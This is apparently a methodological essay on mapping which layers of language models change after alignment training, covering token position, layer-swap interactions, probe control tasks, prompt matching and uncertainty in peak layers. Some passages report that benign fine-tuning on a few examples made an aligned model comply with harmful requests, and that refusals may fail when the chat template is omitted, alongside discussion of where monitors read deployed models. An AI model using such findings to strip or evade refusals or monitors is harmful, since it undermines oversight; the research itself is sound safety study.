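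One study tested token position separately in five models with the template. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest separation was 7.32 at the last token, 2.89 when averaged over tokens, and 0.24 at the first token after the start marker. The study reports only the size of each peak, not its layer, so this test can't show whether token position changed the layer where separation peaked.

In these chat formats, the first token comes before the request, so the separation there should be zero, yet the five models had peaks of 0.20 to 0.26. With 500 prompts in each group, chance gives a standard error of about 0.06, and the largest value over many layers will be several times that. These peaks probably show how much separation rounding noise can produce when the largest value is picked from many layers.

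*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* compares activations between training stages by both layer and token position. It uses layers 7, 15 and 23 and the tokens around the point where a written sum carries a digit. In one comparison, the change was concentrated in layer 23 at the token just before the carried digit, so averaging over the whole text would have diluted it.

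### Crossing lower and upper layers

A crossed design can also test whether a late-layer effect depends on earlier layers. *Same Targets, Different Computation* (Zhou, 2026) combined the lower layers of either a base model or its aligned version with the upper layers of either one, giving four combinations. It measured how much higher each combination scored the aligned model's next token than the base model's, at the first position where those tokens differed. The prompts were plain text and covered conversation, formatting and safety.

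| Source of the lower layers | Effect of replacing the base model's upper layers with the aligned model's |
|---|---|
| Base model | +0.759 |
| Aligned model | +2.439 |

Averaged over five pairs of models, the new upper layers had an effect of 2.439 logits (the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities) with their own lower layers. With the base model's lower layers, the effect was 0.759 logits, less than a third as large. The interaction is the difference between the two, 1.680 logits. A map that attributes the full 2.439 to the upper layers would therefore not show how much their effect depends on changes in the lower layers.

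Not all training has this result. On mathematical prompts, the upper layers of OpenMath2, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained on mathematics, worked about as well with the base model's lower layers (+3.430) as with OpenMath2's own (+3.275).

The interaction also depended on the choice of token. It was 56% as large at randomly chosen later disagreements as at the first one, and 3% as large when Zhou scored the same pair of tokens before the models had begun to disagree.

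### Matching prompts and weighting regions

Matching prompts by length rules out length as an explanation for a difference between harmful and benign inputs. In patching, it also keeps the tokens aligned. But prompts with the same number of tokens in one model may have different numbers in a model with a different tokenizer, and they can still differ in wording. Lee and colleagues took their harmful prompts from AdvBench and two similar datasets, and their benign prompts from Alpaca and a collection of conversations, so phrasing may account for part of the separation between the two groups.

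Pairs that differ in only one detail are better. Laubrock paired true and false statements that differed in a single fact, such as the country a city is in. Harm is harder to isolate, because replacing "bomb" with "bread" also changes the topic. Pairing each harmful prompt with several harmless ones, some on the same topic and some with the same phrasing, would reduce this problem but not remove it.

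A researcher can keep long replies from dominating by averaging within each token region and then weighting the regions equally. But the result depends on where the regions begin and end. In the invented example, weighting the template and response regions equally puts the middle layer ahead, at 0.325 against 0.25. Splitting the response into early and late regions reduces the template's weight from a half to a third, and the layers tie at 0.233, although the measurements are the same.

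Dividing each distance by the typical norm at that layer and position corrects for very long activations. In the invented attention-sink example, stretching the first token's activation by 1% gave a distance of 10, while reversing a coordinate at an ordinary token gave only 6. After scaling, these distances become 0.01 and 0.57. However, scaling can also hide a real change at the first token, where reversing the same coordinate now gives only 0.006. Scaling also affects comparisons between layers, because norms usually grow with depth. Lee and colleagues found that harmful and benign prompts remained separate when every activation had the same length, so length alone didn't explain their result.

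### A benign fine-tune as a baseline

Any further training changes a model's activations, so to see which changes are specific to alignment, a researcher can train the same base model on other material and measure it the same way. Zhou trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B, one on code and one on biomedical text. Each improved in its own field, but their interactions between lower and upper layers were only −0.002 and +0.018 on a general set of prompts. Released instruction-tuned versions of the same base model reached 2.20 on those prompts, so further training alone doesn't produce a large interaction.

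The baseline depends on the prompts, though. On biomedical prompts, the interaction for the biomedical version was 0.283. Neither version had learned to hold a conversation, so a difference between them and an aligned model could come from learning to chat rather than from safety training. A base model trained on ordinary instructions, without safety examples, would be a closer comparison.

Even then, small differences in the training data could matter. In another experiment, Zhou trained pairs of models to give identical replies, with one model receiving instructions in ordinary language and the other in invented codes. The codes raised the interaction by 5.56 logits in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama-3.1-8B. Models trained to give the same replies can therefore differ in how much each layer contributes.

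Starting from an aligned model creates a different problem, because harmless fine-tuning can damage safety. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the instruct version of Qwen-2.5-7B on Alpaca examples. After five examples, it complied with 4% of harmful requests, and after ten it complied with all of them. A layer map of that change would partly show which layers changed as the model stopped refusing, so it wouldn't be a neutral baseline.

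### Random labels for probes

A probe is a classifier trained on a model's activations. High accuracy may mean that the activations contain the property of interest, or that the probe has memorised its training examples. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to distinguish these cases. To test a part-of-speech probe, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence, so a probe could learn the tags only by memorising them. They defined the probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

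The control reversed the order of two layers in ELMo, an earlier kind of language model:

| ELMo layer | Accuracy on parts of speech | Accuracy on random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Second | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |

Probes on the first layer were slightly more accurate, perhaps because they can identify individual words more easily there. The type of probe mattered even more. On the first layer, a small neural network was 97.3% accurate on parts of speech but also 92.8% accurate on random tags, so its selectivity was only 4.5.

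The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still presents control tasks as a standard check, but the original version, which gives each word a random tag, doesn't work at template tokens. A given template token is the same word in every prompt, so it would always get the same tag. Researchers can instead shuffle the harmful and benign labels among prompts. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than chance on new prompts, and Weng and colleagues found that theirs stayed close to chance.

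A control with shuffled labels can't rule out that a probe relies on cues in the wording. A probe that relies on the phrasing of one dataset will still do badly on shuffled labels, so its selectivity will be high even though it has learned nothing about harm.

There are also objections to using selectivity to compare layers. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the activations came from an untrained model, so this accuracy depends on the activations as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb but always has one tag in the control task. The best strategy in that task is pure memorisation, which makes it an odd comparison for real language. Selectivity could therefore rise after alignment training because words had become harder to identify, even if harm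 had not become easier to detect.

### Uncertainty in the peak layer

The highest-scoring layer can lead the others by a margin too small to matter. *SpanUQ* (2026) trained probes on Qwen3-14B to predict uncertainty in its answers, and the five best layers, all between 21 and 26, scored from 0.893 to 0.897. In *Safety-Oriented Routing Analysis of Mixtral MoE Under Benign and Harmful Prompts* (2026), a measure of how strongly a layer favours one of its specialised subnetworks peaked at 0.298 in layer 15 for benign prompts and at 0.303 in layer 8 for harmful ones. We can't tell whether this shift is meaningful without knowing how high layer 8 was on benign prompts and how much the curves vary.

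Resampling gives an uncertainty range for the peak layer. The researcher draws a new set of prompts from the original set, with repeats allowed, recalculates the whole map and notes which layer ranks first. After a thousand repetitions, layer 17 might rank first in 55% of the maps, layer 18 in 35% and other layers in the rest. Each draw should keep matched prompts together, as well as all the tokens from each prompt. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) followed a similar rule for probes in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*. They never tested a probe on a reasoning chain used to train it, because activations within a chain are strongly correlated.

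Using too few prompts can make the wrong layer come out ahead. Suppose one layer's true average lead over another is 0.01, and the lead varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.10. With 100 prompts, the average lead has a standard error of 0.01, and the wrong layer comes out ahead about 16% of the time. With 400 prompts, that falls to about 2%. *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis* (2026) used only 16 pairs of prompts. Its 95% intervals were typically 3.36 units wide, and 26 of the 42 included the pass mark of 3.5. The estimates also tended to be too high, because the method chose the direction that best separated the available prompts.

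For that reason, each resample must repeat the search for the best layer. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selects its attention heads once, before resampling, and acknowledges that its intervals apply only to that selection. Resampling the candidates instead of the prompts can also give misleading ranges. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) chose the best of 100 trained probes and found that ordinary resampling kept selecting the same one, which made the result look more certain than it was.

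Reporting a group of layers is often more accurate than naming one. To choose layers for detecting harm, Weng and colleagues kept neighbouring layers whose accuracy was within one standard error of the best, which gave layers 11 to 13 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They gave no such range for the peaks in their plain-text comparison of base and aligned models. The peak was later in the aligned model in three pairs, earlier in two and unchanged in one, but some of those shifts may be noise.

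A peak can also be quite stable. *COSMIC* (2025), which searches layers and tokens together for a refusal direction, selected the same layer and token in 10 of 12 cases when the models' refusal behaviour was changed during selection.

Resampling can't correct a bias that all the prompts share, so a peak caused by AdvBench's phrasing could have a very narrow range. The range also describes only the peak of the average. More prompts would narrow it, but the peaks for single prompts could remain as scattered as those in *MENTIS*.

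### The dispute over weights

Deployed chat models normally receive their chat template with every request, so one can object that plain-text prompts are irrelevant and that an average over both formats describes a model nobody uses. *The Convergence Gap* treats its templated results as the main ones for much the same reason. Weighting the formats equally isn't neutral, since it matches no actual pattern of use.

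This is a good argument for some purposes, but the right weights depend on the question.

| Question | Format | Tokens and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Where should a monitor read a deployed model? | Chat template only | Tokens available before the monitor must act; prompts like those in real use |
| Where did training change how the model processes a request? | The same format for both models, with each format reported separately | The same tokens in both models; matched harmful and benign prompts |
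| Could refusals fail without the template? | Plain text, compared with the template | End of the prompt and first reply tokens; mainly harmful prompts |

The weights for the second question can't come from deployment, because a base model has no standard chat format. The third question matters for downloadable models, because anyone running one can leave out the template. Maczan adds that a study that tests models only with their templates measures the template's effect along with the model's.

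Weighting prompts by their frequency in real use may be unhelpful, even for a deployed model. If one request in a thousand is harmful, harmful prompts would get 0.1% of the weight, and the map would show almost nothing about refusals. A researcher studying refusals would have to give those prompts far more weight.
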